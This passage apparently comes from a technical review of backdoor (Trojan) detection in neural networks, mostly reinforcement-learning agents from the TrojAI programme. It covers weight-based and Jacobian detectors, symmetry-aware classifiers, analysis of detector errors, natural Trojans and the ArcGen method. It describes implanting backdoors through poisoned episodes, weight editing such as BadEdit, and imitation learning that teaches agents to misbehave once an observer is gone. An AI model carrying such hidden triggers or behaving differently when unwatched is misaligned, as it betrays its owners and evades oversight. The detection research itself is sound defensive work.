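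The best evidence against the objection comes from 400 networks that Huster and colleagues trained from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Some of the backdoored networks have a checkerboard trigger, which makes a small total change to the image, and others have a watermark, which changes no pixel by much. Benign and backdoored networks of the same architecture are equally accurate (0.90 for fully connected networks and 0.93 for convolutional ones), so the detector can't simply be picking out the less accurate networks. With sorted parameters, 20 training networks were enough for the detector to reach an AUC above 0.95.

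Huster and colleagues then trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. When trained on the watermark and tested on the checkerboard, the sorted version scored 0.83 on fully connected networks and 0.97 on convolutional ones. With the triggers swapped, it scored 1.00 and 0.99. The unsorted version scored between 0.45 and 0.63.

This is good evidence that the detector hadn't just memorised a trigger, but weaker evidence that it had learned what Trojans do to weights. The same researchers made both sets of backdoored networks, so any habit of theirs that left a trace in the weights of one set would probably leave it in the other. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, since further training can keep changing a network's weights long after its accuracy has levelled off.

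The crudest version of the objection fails when every model descends from one known source. In TrojAI's image and text rounds, the benign models are fine-tuned too, so fine-tuning alone can't distinguish the backdoored ones, and the base version still scored 0.96 or more in three of the four rounds. Normalising the difference from the source also removes some of the effect of longer training, as in the example with three weights. But weight analysis is easier in this case because the models are so similar, and that similarity would also make smaller quirks of the training procedure easier to detect. If a user had the wrong source, the suspect model would differ from the reference by far more than any training example did, but the classifier would still return a probability, with no warning.

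## Signatures in how a policy responds to ordinary observations

Acharya and colleagues, from TrojAI's SRI International team, examined how a policy evaluates ordinary observations, which weight analysis does not measure. Their detector needs only labelled agents and clean observations, with no trigger. Reese and colleagues report that it reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld.

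### What the Jacobian measures

A policy network gives each action a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives

J[a, k] = ∂zₐ / ∂oₖ,

where zₐ is the score of action a and oₖ is the k-th number in the observation. Each entry says how fast one score would change if one number in the observation changed slightly. A LavaWorld agent has 3 actions and sees 147 numbers, so its Jacobian at any one observation has 441 entries.

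Agents like these usually also learn a value output, which predicts how much reward is still to come. SRI differentiates this output too, which adds another 147 entries if the value is a single number. An agent doesn't need its value output to act, so a vendor could leave it out of the file.

An invented example shows what a Jacobian can reveal. Suppose an agent sees only two numbers: ℓ, which is 1 if there is lava ahead and 0 otherwise, and t, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the view matches the trigger. Let z be the score for going forward minus the score for turning, so that the agent goes forward when z is positive. Compare three agents:

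- benign: z = 2 − 4ℓ
- gradual Trojan: z = 2 − 4ℓ + 3ℓt
- threshold Trojan: z = 2 − 4ℓ + 6·max(0, ℓ + t − 1.5)

Each cell below gives z, followed by its derivatives with respect to ℓ and t.

| Observation | Benign | Gradual Trojan | Threshold Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava, t = 0 | 2; (−4, 0) | 2; (−4, 0) | 2; (−4, 0) |
| Lava, t = 0 | −2; (−4, 0) | −2; (−4, 3) | −2; (−4, 0) |
| Lava, t = 0.6 | −2; (−4, 0) | −0.2; (−2.2, 3) | −1.4; (2, 6) |
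| Lava, t = 1 | −2; (−4, 0) | 1; (−1, 3) | 1; (2, 6) |

All three agents turn away from lava unless the full trigger is present. With lava ahead and no trigger, they have the same score, but the gradual Trojan has a derivative of 3 where the benign agent has 0. The threshold Trojan is better hidden because its extra unit is off, and its Jacobian is therefore identical to the benign agent's, until the view partly resembles the trigger. At t = 0.6, it still turns away, but its derivative for lava has changed from −4 to +2.

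Reese and colleagues illustrate the same idea with two real agents facing the same lava. Attributions measure how much each part of the observation counts for or against an action. The benign agent has some negative attributions that discourage it from entering the lava, while the Trojaned agent has no negative attributions. The detection scores are much better evidence, since this example covers only one pair of agents.

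### Why would a Trojan affect clean observations?

Reese and colleagues attribute the difference to Trojaned agents' skewed understanding of rewards, and say these agents might assign a high value to states that lead into lava. This can't be the whole explanation, because a backdoored agent avoids lava when the trigger is absent. A network with enough spare capacity could in principle keep its two behaviours separate, as the threshold Trojan mostly does.

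Research on image classifiers offers a more specific reason to expect such signatures. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) measured how much each unit in a network's last hidden layer contributed, on clean images, to classes the network did not choose. Suppose a trigger makes a network label dogs as cats. On a clean picture of a dog, the units that encode the trigger still contribute to "cat", but not enough to change the answer. Sikka and colleagues call these units "ghost neurons". Their detector gradually increases the activity of the suspect units and records how accuracy falls for each class. Accuracy falls faster in backdoored networks than in benign ones. The detector beat earlier methods by about 10% on benchmarks with over 1,000 models, using a few clean images and no triggers.

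They also argue mathematically that training concentrates a Trojan in a few units, assuming the trigger still works after small changes. This assumption is reasonable for a sticker on a road sign, which a camera sees from many angles. It fits Colorful Memory poorly, because Ashcraft and colleagues trained agents there to ignore patterns that nearly matched the trigger. Agents may also have no single target action for the ghost neurons to make more likely.

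Randomized LavaWorld has a more direct source of leakage. During training, the altered reward stays in effect after the cross leaves the agent's view, but these agents have no memory. They must therefore sometimes have been rewarded for entering lava when they could not tell their observations from clean ones. This should make them slightly less likely to avoid lava in the clean environment too. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by restoring the ordinary reward whenever the cross leaves the agent's view, retraining the agents, and checking whether they become harder to detect.

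### From Jacobians to a verdict

The detector computes a Jacobian at each of many clean observations and flattens each one into a list. It also measures the entropy of the action probabilities, which is low when the agent strongly prefers one action. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 have an entropy of 0.64.

The order in which the defender lists the observations shouldn't affect the verdict. SRI therefore uses a kind of neural network called DeepSets, which has the form

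D = ρ( φ(v₁) + φ(v₂) + … + φ(vₙ) ),

where vᵢ holds the features from the i-th observation. The same small network φ processes every observation, and a second network ρ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts φ and ρ together on the labelled agents. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, the classifier doesn't have to learn from examples that order is irrelevant.

The arbitrary order of hidden units, which makes weight analysis difficult, doesn't affect the Jacobian. Its rows are actions and its columns are entries of the observation, and both have the same meaning in every LavaWorld agent. If an attacker shuffles or rescales the hidden units without changing the network's outputs, the Jacobian stays the same. Convolutional and fully connected agents have Jacobians of the same shape, so a single classifier can handle both. This probably helps explain why Acharya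 and colleagues found that their detector worked on modified architectures.

Computing exact derivatives requires white-box access. A user with black-box access could estimate them by changing one number in the observation at a time, which takes 147 extra queries per observation in LavaWorld, but would not have the value output.

### How far does it transfer?

Simple weight statistics matched the Jacobian detector's score of 0.99 on LavaWorld. On Randomized LavaWorld, the Jacobian detector scored 0.98, compared with 0.95 for weight statistics and 0.89 for the best linear weight classifier. With 296 test agents, the standard error of its score is about 0.008, so its lead over weight statistics is probably real but not large.

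More impressively, the detector got this score "without any tuning for the new environments", according to Reese and colleagues. This seems to mean that SRI trained the classifier on LavaWorld agents and applied it unchanged to the new ones. It could also mean that SRI retrained it on the new agents with the old settings, which would be a much weaker result. Acharya and colleagues claim that their method works in transfer settings with novel environments, which supports the first reading.

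If that is right, the classifier can't just be recognising the effects of LavaWorld's oversized inputs, because the agents in Randomized LavaWorld never received any. That possibility was a serious worry about the weight-based scores on LavaWorld. The two environments are still similar, though, since both are gridworlds where the agent has to reach a goal and the Trojan behaviour is walking into lava. A robot in Safety Gymnasium has different sensors and continuous actions, so its Jacobian has a different shape and the same classifier couldn't accept it as input.

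Transfer also doesn't rule out that the detector responds to longer training. Policies usually become more confident as they train, which lowers their entropy and tends to increase their derivatives. If the backdoored agents trained for longer than the benign ones in both rounds, a classifier could learn this difference in one round and use it in the other.

### Which observations should the defender use?

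Clean data from LavaWorld never contains the trigger, which pushes observations far outside their usual range. A Jacobian measures the effect of small changes, so it gives very little information about how the policy behaves at that distance. The detector has to rely on side effects of the Trojan that appear within the usual range.

Those side effects are probably easiest to find where the Trojan behaviour and the ordinary task call for different actions, such as directly in front of lava. In an open part of the grid they may not show at all, as in the first row of the invented example. A competent agent spends little time facing lava at close range, so the defender could make it take some random actions or edit the environment to place it next to lava. Reese and colleagues attribute the 0.99 to adequate sampling over extended episodes. They also suggest using trigger inversion to find states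 in which the agent nearly fails, and examining its Jacobian there. That would reintroduce a search for the trigger, but even a partly successful search could be useful.

The defender also has to decide whether each agent should collect its own observations. If each agent does, the classifier can use differences in where agents go as well as in how they respond, and some of those differences may have nothing to do with Trojans. Giving every agent the same stored observations avoids this and removes the need for a simulator. But a stored set might miss situations that a backdoored agent is unusually likely to get into.

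Randomized LavaWorld gives the defender more evidence. The full cross is very rare, but four of its five squares appear together in about one clean episode in 100 (or one in 32 if the outer ring of the grid is wall). A defender who runs 500 clean episodes can therefore expect about five near-crosses, though probably no full cross. An agent like the threshold Trojan could behave normally at each near-cross and still have a very different Jacobian from a benign agent's.

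But five near-crosses are easily lost among thousands of ordinary observations, especially if the agent isn't facing them. DeepSets adds up the contributions of all the observations, so φ would have to learn to give these few an unusually large weight. Building extra near-crosses into the environment would help, but only a defender who already suspected a cross would think to do this.

Colorful Memory would be a harder test. Its agents learned to ignore near matches to the trigger, but their Jacobians might still reveal the backdoor, because a score that changes sharply between a near match and an exact match tends to have large derivatives somewhere in between. The agents also have memory, and some see the trigger in the starting room but act on it only at the end of the corridor. The defender would therefore need the derivatives of an action's score with respect to earlier observations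 as well as the current one.

### Classifiers with the symmetry built in

DeepSets ignores the order of a single list, but both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix can be reordered. SRI developed a general way to build such symmetries into a classifier. Reese and colleagues introduce the method with a function f(x₀, x₁, x₂) whose value must not depend on the order of its three inputs.

Up to second order, the function's Taylor series is

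f = a + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

It has one coefficient a, three b's and nine c's, or 13 in total. (Strictly, c₀₁ and c₁₀ multiply the same product, so merging such pairs would leave ten.) Now swap x₀ and x₁. The function has to stay the same for every possible input, so the coefficients must match term by term, which requires b₀ = b₁, c₀₀ = c₁₁ and c₀₂ = c₁₂. The other swaps give similar equations. Together they force all three b's to equal a single number b, the three c's on the diagonal to equal c₀, and the other six to equal c₁. Only four free coefficients remain:

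f = a + b·Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁)·Σxᵢ² + c₁·(Σxᵢ)².

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3 in any order, the sum is 6 and the sum of squares is 14, so f = a + 6b + 14(c₀ − c₁) + 36c₁. With 100 inputs, the full series has 10,101 coefficients and the symmetric one still has four. That is a huge saving when there are only a couple of hundred labelled models to learn from. The computation also gets cheaper, since its cost grows in proportion to the number of inputs instead of its square. (Four coefficients are enough only up to second order. More complicated symmetric functions need further terms.)

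Every term that survives is built from sums over all positions. The same holds for matrices, where the sums can multiply entries that share a row or a column. One such quantity is

Σₖ Σᵢ Σⱼ XᵢₖXⱼₖ,

which is the sum of the squared column totals. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the column totals are 7 and 5, so the result is 49 + 25 = 74. For the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 0), it is 64 + 16 = 80. Reordering the rows or columns of either matrix changes nothing. Sorted weights can't distinguish these two matrices, but this sum can.

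A long Taylor series makes a poor classifier in practice, so SRI uses these sums as one step in a neural network. Each layer applies a small linear map at every position of the matrix, then a pooling step, then another linear map. The pooling step combines each entry with averages over its row and column, products of features at the same position, and sums of products across rows and columns. Reordering the input's rows reorders the output's rows in the same way. SRI can therefore stack several layers, with a nonlinear function between them, and average over all positions at the end to remove the dependence on order. Stacking also produces complicated interactions without a separate coefficient for each one. However, products of many weights can become very large, and Reese and colleagues say that keeping the training stable needs further research.

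SRI tried several kinds of input, including confusion matrices, which record how often a network labels one class as another. The rows and columns of a confusion matrix list the same classes, so they have to be reordered together. For text models, SRI reduced the output scores to quantiles, which also don't depend on order. One detector could therefore learn from sentence classification, question answering and the labelling of names, even though these tasks have outputs of different shapes.

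| Input to the classifier | TrojAI round | Triggered inputs? | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and eigenvalue histograms | text, January 2022 | no | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Weight and eigenvalue histograms | object detection, August 2022 | no | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Weight and eigenvalue histograms | image classification, September 2022 | no | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Weight and eigenvalue histograms | PDF malware, December 2022 | no | 0.67 | 0.62 |
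| Weight and eigenvalue histograms | LavaWorld, July 2023 | no | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Raw weights | PDF malware, December 2022 | no | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Histograms of weight gradients | image classification, September 2022 | yes | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Histograms of weight gradients | PDF malware, December 2022 | yes | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Histograms of weight gradients | object detection, February 2023 | yes | 0.51 | 0.76 |
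| Confusion matrices | object detection, February 2023 | yes | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The scores without triggered inputs are a bit disappointing given the elegance of the mathematics. On PDF malware, learning from raw weights worked better than histograms (0.80 against 0.67), but ICSI's simple statistics reached 0.99. One likely reason is that SRI's classifiers also treat a network's layers as interchangeable. SRI hoped this would help with unfamiliar architectures, but it discards information about which layer a weight belongs to, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold. Processing raw weights also takes a lot of memory. Ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 gigabytes on SRI's graphics card, so the team tried this version only on the small malware classifiers.

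The gradient and confusion-matrix classifiers generally did better, but their problem is easier because they are given triggered inputs. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger would first have to find inputs that activate the backdoor. Even then the inputs may not work, and Reese and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the 0.51 on object detection. Confusion matrices are also hard to adapt to agents, since an observation usually has no single correct action to compare with the agent's choice.

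## Which models the TrojAI detectors misjudged

The evaluators who built the TrojAI models recorded how they made each one, so they could look for patterns in the detectors' mistakes. They could also use the holdout models to check whether the published scores were inflated.

### Scores on the training, test and holdout sets

A team can overfit its detector to the training models, or to the test set through repeated submissions. Reese and colleagues checked for both kinds of overfitting in the image-classification round of February 2021, which had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models.

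Detectors often scored better on the training set. The graphs show these gaps but don't give their sizes. The clearest example is a team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities. Its second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and was the team's first to meet the programme's target. Test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores for any of the teams shown, so there was no visible sign that repeated submissions had led to overfitting to the test set.

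The evaluators didn't repeat this analysis for agents, where the smaller test sets make the problem more likely. Suppose a team submits ten detectors to Colorful Memory, each with a true ROC-AUC of 0.80. With 48 test agents, the standard error is about 0.06, so if the detectors' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 0.89 on average. With 288 models, it would score about 0.84. Versions of one detector tend to make similar mistakes, so in practice the best score would be closer to 0.80.

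Detectors built for one of three image rounds also lost accuracy when the evaluators tested them on models from another. The Purdue and Rutgers team got better at building detectors that transferred between rounds, and some of its detectors for the February 2021 round also did well on models from August 2020. SRI's detectors for the February 2021 round did not transfer to the earlier rounds.

### Relating mistakes to the properties of a model

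To find out which models were hard to judge, the evaluators took every detector with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. For each detector, they recorded facts about every test model, such as its size, trigger and performance, and whether the detector had judged it correctly. They then trained a decision tree to predict from these facts whether the detector would be right.

Shapley values divide each of the tree's predictions among the properties. Suppose the tree predicts an 87% chance of a correct verdict on average, 80% given only that the network is deep, 83% given only that it is narrow, and 70% given both. Depth lowers the prediction by 7 points when considered first and by 13 when considered after width, so its Shapley value is the average, −10 points. The value for width is −7, and the two add up to the full drop of 17. The evaluators averaged the absolute values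 over all the models, which shows how much a property matters but not whether it helps or hurts. To find the direction, they compared the detectors' accuracy on models with and without the property.

The method gave no usable result for Randomized LavaWorld. The 19 detectors that qualified had an average ROC-AUC of 0.989, but the trees predicted the detectors' mistakes poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 53%. The detectors probably made too few mistakes to reveal a pattern. LavaWorld is missing from the analysis, perhaps because the evaluators left out rounds that teams solved too quickly.

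The trees for the other two agent rounds had F1 scores of 97% and 100%, but these scores may be inflated. The evaluators set no limit on the trees' depth and appear to have scored them partly on the verdicts used to train them. A tree with no depth limit can memorise 48 or 80 verdicts without finding any pattern that would hold for new agents.

### Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium

Seventeen detectors qualified in Colorful Memory, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.947, and eight in Safety Gymnasium, with an average of 0.950. So several teams could detect backdoors in agents with memory and in agents with continuous actions. The table compares the share of correct verdicts on agents with and without each property. (The numbers of agents come from dividing the published counts of verdicts by the number of detectors.)

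| Round | Property | Agents with it | Correct verdicts | Agents without it | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful Memory | clean reward of 0.915 or more | 40 | 85% | 8 | 95% |
| Colorful Memory | no trigger pattern at the end of the corridor | 16 | 77% | 32 | 92% |
| Colorful Memory | 100% success in the poisoned environment | 24 | 85% | 24 | 89% |
| Colorful Memory | critic with two hidden layers of 32 units | 24 | 82% | 24 | 92% |
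| Safety Gymnasium | second trigger block at an offset above about 200 | 34 | 82% | 46 | 95% |
| Safety Gymnasium | success rate of 98.5% or more | 37 | 84% | 43 | 94% |
| Safety Gymnasium | deeper network | 40 | 84% | 40 | 95% |
| Safety Gymnasium | narrower network | 40 | 85% | 40 | 94% |

The third row probably just separates backdoored agents from benign ones, because the backdoored Colorful Memory agents carry out their Trojan essentially every time and about half of the 48 agents are backdoored. If so, the detectors correctly classified 85% of the backdoored agents and 89% of the benign ones. Reese and colleagues conclude from the row that more successful attacks tend to be harder to detect, but on this reading it contains no information about how reliable the triggers are.

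High-scoring agents are harder to judge, possibly for a similar reason. In Colorful Memory, benign agents earn less reward than backdoored ones, so most of the eight low scorers are probably benign. In Safety Gymnasium, benign agents succeed slightly more often, so the low scorers there are more likely to be backdoored. In both rounds, a detector could do well on low scorers by learning which group they usually belong to. The evaluators could check this by comparing high and low scorers within each group.

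The results for network size are more informative because the evaluators deliberately varied depth and width. Deeper networks were harder to judge, but wider ones were easier. Both should have been harder if spare capacity alone made a Trojan easier to hide.

The missing trigger pattern at the end of the corridor is difficult to interpret. It may mean that the agent's only trigger is in the starting room, and that the agent has to remember it until it chooses an object. A detector that examines one observation at a time would have difficulty with such agents.

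The evaluators also list four wall patterns as hard to detect. Each accounts for only 17 verdicts, one from each of the 17 detectors on a single agent. Only five detectors were right about the hardest one. That agent would be worth examining closely, but one agent isn't enough to establish that the wall colours made it hard to classify.

The same problem affects the published margins of error, which treat every verdict as independent. For the 16 agents in the second row, the margin is 5 percentage points. If all 17 detectors failed on the same agents, the margin would be about 21 points. The true margin is probably in between, since different teams' detectors make different mistakes. In an image round, combining detectors from three teams reduced cross-entropy on the holdout set to 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the best combination from a single team.

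In the September 2022 image round, detectors missed backdoors much more often in models without a filter-like trigger that covers the whole image. In the object-detection round of August 2022, they correctly classified 67% of models with a trigger that changes an object's label and 89% of the others. They also correctly classified 94% of models trained for fewer than four epochs (passes over the data), but only 75% of models trained for longer. This fits the earlier finding that Meta Neural Trojan Detection is sensitive to the length of training.

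Less accurate models were harder for the detectors to judge in February 2021, but more accurate models were harder in September 2022. Both the models and the detectors changed between those dates, so neither result supports a general rule.

### Triggers that work only part of the time

An attacker may be satisfied with an unreliable trigger. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can try it five times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Such a Trojan may also need fewer poisoned examples, which could make it harder to detect.

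The evaluators tested this only on the language models discussed earlier. In question answering, weak triggers made little difference, and the detectors with higher original scores didn't lose noticeably more than the others. In a later round, weak triggers reduced one detector to about chance. That round counted a model as having weak triggers if none of them worked more than 95% of the time, so some could have worked nearly every time.

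The evidence for agents is only indirect. Randomized LavaWorld probably includes many agents whose Trojans succeed less than 95% of the time, yet the best detectors ranked almost every pair of agents correctly. If the test set includes those agents, the detectors could recognize them despite their unreliable triggers. Running the existing detectors on NIST's 349 leftover agents from this round would be a more direct test, because some of those agents may have missed NIST's standards.

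### False alarms from ordinary errors

A network that often mistakes one class for another can look backdoored, because many different changes to an image will produce the same wrong label. Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed after training to make a network fail, cause a similar problem because they exist for benign networks too. A detector searching for a small patch that changes the label may find an adversarial patch for a benign network and report a Trojan.

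The evaluators tried to reduce both problems by selecting accurate models and using adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial inputs so that it learns to resist them. Teams still had to write filters to remove false alarms. A downloaded agent may not have passed any quality test, so false alarms could be more common in practice than in TrojAI.

Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and counted the benign test models that at least half of the teams misjudged. Across the first twelve rounds, none of which used agents, they found 126 such models out of 1,730, or 7%. The share in each round ranged from 1% to 14%.

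To see what the misjudged models had in common, the evaluators compared them with 10,000 randomly chosen groups of the same size. In the February 2021 round, the only training setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which tended to be higher in the misjudged models. Adversarial training was meant to prevent false alarms and may instead have caused some. But only six models were misjudged in that round, and the evaluators tested many settings at the 95% level, so one could easily have stood out by chance.

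In the following round, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. Training on those reviews may cause undesirable behavior in a model, or the detectors may be poor at judging models trained on them.

### Natural Trojans

A natural Trojan is a weakness that a model learns from ordinary data, without any tampering, and that someone could exploit like a backdoor. For example, if a classifier of aerial photographs learns to associate sports fields with schools, an army could disguise a base as a school by building a football pitch on it.

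*EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 benign models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from implanted ones. By the evaluators' count, most teams misjudged only 2 of 72 benign test models in the same round. The two figures measure different things, since a model can contain a natural backdoor without most teams' best detectors flagging it, especially after the teams have added filters.

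The evaluators also searched for natural Trojans directly by optimising patches to make each image classifier in the September 2022 round mislabel traffic signs. Large patches often worked on benign and backdoored networks alike. Small patches on the sign, which resemble the round's implanted triggers, were less reliable. None seems to have worked more than 80% of the time, except those that had rediscovered an implanted trigger, whereas the implanted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores.

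This round was a poor test of that claim because most teams misjudged only one of its 108 benign models. A round with many false alarms, such as the one with the grocery reviews, would have been more informative.

The evaluators also propose a way to measure natural weaknesses without designing a patch. Let Y be the true class of an input and Z some attribute that shouldn't affect it, such as the time of day. The measure is

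P(error | Z = z, Y = y) − P(error | Z = z′, Y = y),

the change in the error rate when only the attribute changes. They tried it on a satellite-image classifier that was right 67% of the time. For military facilities, the error rate in pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times by about 14 standard errors. They had searched many time windows for the largest difference, but chance can't plausibly explain one that large. The hour may still stand in for something else, such as where the pictures were taken. They did not go on to check whether models with larger weaknesses cause more false alarms.

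The same measure would suit Colorful Memory, with Y as the object the agent has to match and Z as the colours of certain wall squares. A benign agent that often chose wrongly when three squares were red would have a natural Trojan.

### Which label should such a model carry?

Suppose a Randomized LavaWorld agent has learned by accident to walk into any cross of lava. TrojAI would label it benign because nobody poisoned its training, but it would be as dangerous to its owner as a backdoored agent.

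*EX-RAY* defends distinguishing natural backdoors from implanted ones. It argues that natural backdoors are inevitable when classes resemble each other, so the model's makers shouldn't be blamed for them, and that users can allow for the weakness. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that natural backdoors are widespread and as dangerous as implanted ones, because an attacker can construct a trigger for a clean model without poisoning it.

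These positions are compatible, because whether somebody tampered with a model is a separate question from whether it is safe to use. A buyer needs to know about tampering to decide whether to trust the seller, and about safety to decide whether to run the agent.

A single pair of labels forces a detector to answer both questions at once, which can limit its score. Suppose a share f of benign agents looks exactly like the backdoored ones to a detector. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, it can only guess when it compares one of these agents with a backdoored one, so its ROC-AUC can't exceed

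(1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2.

If f is 40%, the limit is 0.80. A detector that reads weights might exceed the limit for detectors based on behaviour, because accidental and deliberate training could leave different traces in the weights. But it would do so by detecting how the agent was trained, so it would classify the dangerous agent in the example as benign.

It would be better to give each agent two labels, one for tampering and one for exploitable weaknesses. Assigning the second would take a lot of work, because someone would have to search every benign agent for triggers. Even then, failing to find any would not prove that none exist.

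### How new were the held-out Trojans?

The meaning of a good score on hidden agents depends on how their Trojans differ from those in the training set. The trigger may be a new instance of a familiar type, such as a different pattern of wall colours. It may be a new type, as when a detector trained on agents triggered by altered sensor readings has to judge one triggered by a cross of lava. Or the attacker may have inserted the Trojan in a new way, for example by editing weights directly instead of changing the reward during training.

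| Round | What varies between the backdoored agents' triggers | What the hidden agents could test |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | the constant added to or multiplied with the observation | new constants |
| Randomized LavaWorld | nothing, since all use a cross of five lava squares | new agents with the same trigger |
| Colorful Memory | the wall colours and their location | new colour patterns |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | the positions of the two blocks | new positions |

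Within each round, the hidden agents' triggers were at most new instances of a type seen in training. Even in LavaWorld, some hidden agents probably share their constant with training agents, because only 196 constants are possible. The evaluators used poisoned episodes to insert the Trojans in all four rounds, so no round tested the detectors on Trojans inserted another way.

The objection of Harikumar and colleagues, that no training set can cover every kind of trigger, is mainly about new types. The best evidence on this for agents is SRI's Jacobian detector, if SRI really did apply it to Randomized LavaWorld after training it only on LavaWorld. For image classifiers, Meta Neural Trojan Detection also coped with some new ways of inserting a Trojan. (A new network architecture is a separate challenge, even when the trigger and the insertion method are familiar.)

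The evaluators also inserted Trojans into agents in other ways that they did not use in a public round. In a multi-agent environment called Pursuit, they fine-tuned an already trained agent with an altered reward. They also used imitation learning, in which an agent copies examples of behaviour instead of learning from rewards, to teach agents to misbehave once an observer was no longer a threat.

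Direct weight editing would be a harder test. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which implants a backdoor in a language model by changing selected weights, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. If attackers could do the same to an agent, they would need no poisoned episodes or extra training, so a detector that had learned to recognise either would probably miss the backdoor.

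## ArcGen: detecting backdoors in architectures absent from the training set

Someone who downloads an agent doesn't choose its architecture. The network may be deeper than any in the labelled set, or use a different kind of layer, even if the trigger and the way the attacker inserted it are familiar.

Unfamiliar architectures are a problem for a detector that takes weights as input. With LavaWorld's 147 inputs, a fully connected layer of 64 units has 9,408 weights, and one of 128 units has 18,816. A linear classifier trained on the smaller layer has no coefficients for half of the larger layer's weights. Summary statistics avoid this mismatch, because every matrix has a norm and a standard deviation, but the same value can mean different things in different architectures. Common initialization rules give smaller weights to units with more inputs, so a standard deviation that is unusual in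 a narrow network may be ordinary in a wide one. Reese and colleagues add that backdoors may leave clearer traces in some families of networks than in others.

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) and Universal Litmus Patterns both judge a network by its outputs on a few optimised queries, so they can run on any architecture with the right number of classes. For example, any classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign returns 43 probabilities per image, whatever its layers look like. But the detectors may not work on architectures they weren't trained on. In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained both detectors on three architectures and tested them on those three and three others. The table gives the AUCs of both detectors and of their own, ArcGen, for traffic-sign classifiers with a patch trigger.

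| Architecture | In the training set? | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | no | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | no | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | no | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Yang and colleagues plotted the outputs and found that those of different architectures fall in separate regions, even for the same queries. Adding the same amount to every network's score would not change the AUC, so an AUC near 0.5 means that the differences the classifier learned no longer separate benign networks from backdoored ones.

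### Removing the architecture from the features

Like MNTD, ArcGen joins the output probabilities of a network fᵢ on its tuned queries into one list, pᵢ. MNTD gives this list straight to the classifier, but ArcGen first passes it through two fully connected layers, called alignment layers, which produce a new list of the same length:

eᵢ = A(pᵢ).

A small classifier c then turns eᵢ into a score. ArcGen uses the extra layers because no choice of queries can fully remove an architecture's effect on a model's outputs.

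Four pressures shape the queries and the alignment layers during training. The first is the same as in MNTD, the average penalty ℓ over the n training networks and their labels bᵢ:

L_target = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(c(eᵢ), bᵢ).

The next loss involves an opponent. Yang and colleagues train a second small network, the discriminator g, to guess from eᵢ which architecture fᵢ has. Its loss is

L_disc = −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln g(aᵢ | eᵢ),

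where aᵢ is the true architecture and g(aᵢ | eᵢ) is the probability that the discriminator gives it. The queries and alignment layers are trained on the opposite goal,

L_distribution = −L_disc,

so they change in whatever way makes the architecture harder to guess. With three architectures, a discriminator that gives the right one a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. If the features contain no information about the architecture, it can do no better than ⅓ for each, and its loss rises to ln 3, or 1.10. One backward pass trains both sides, because a gradient reversal layer between them leaves the features alone on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.

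This loss compares whole groups of networks. A further term compares individual backdoored networks. The defender plants the same backdoor, with the same trigger and target label, in each architecture, and then penalises differences between their features:

L_sample = Σₜ 1/(nₜ(nₜ − 1)) · Σ_{k≠l} (1 − cos(eₖ, eₗ)).

Here t runs over the backdoors, nₜ is the number of networks that carry backdoor t, and k and l run over pairs of those networks. The bracketed term is the cosine distance, which depends on the direction of a list but not its length. For example, the features (1, 2) and (2, 4) are at distance 0, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) are at distance 0.2. Training applies this term once every five passes through the networks and minimises L_target + λ·L_distribution at every step, with λ set to 1.

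Training with the alignment losses alone could make the features useless. An alignment layer that produced the same list for every network would remove all information about the architecture, but also all information about whether the network is backdoored. L_target prevents this, but only for the architectures in the training set. The formulas don't guarantee that a backdoored network with a new architecture will have features similar to those of other backdoored networks.

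ArcGen applies the fourth pressure by setting a random selection of each training network's weights to zero, which Yang and colleagues call architecture randomisation. Kolouri and colleagues had the same aim when they switched off random units while training their litmus patterns. The name "architecture randomisation" overstates the change, since zeroing weights doesn't add layers or turn a convolutional network into a transformer.

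### Results on the held-out architectures

Yang and colleagues trained 16,896 networks. For digits, small photographs and traffic signs, the defender has 256 benign and 256 backdoored networks for each of the three training architectures. The defender's backdoored networks use MNTD's random mixture of triggers, while those in the test set use either a patch or a faint pattern over the whole image.

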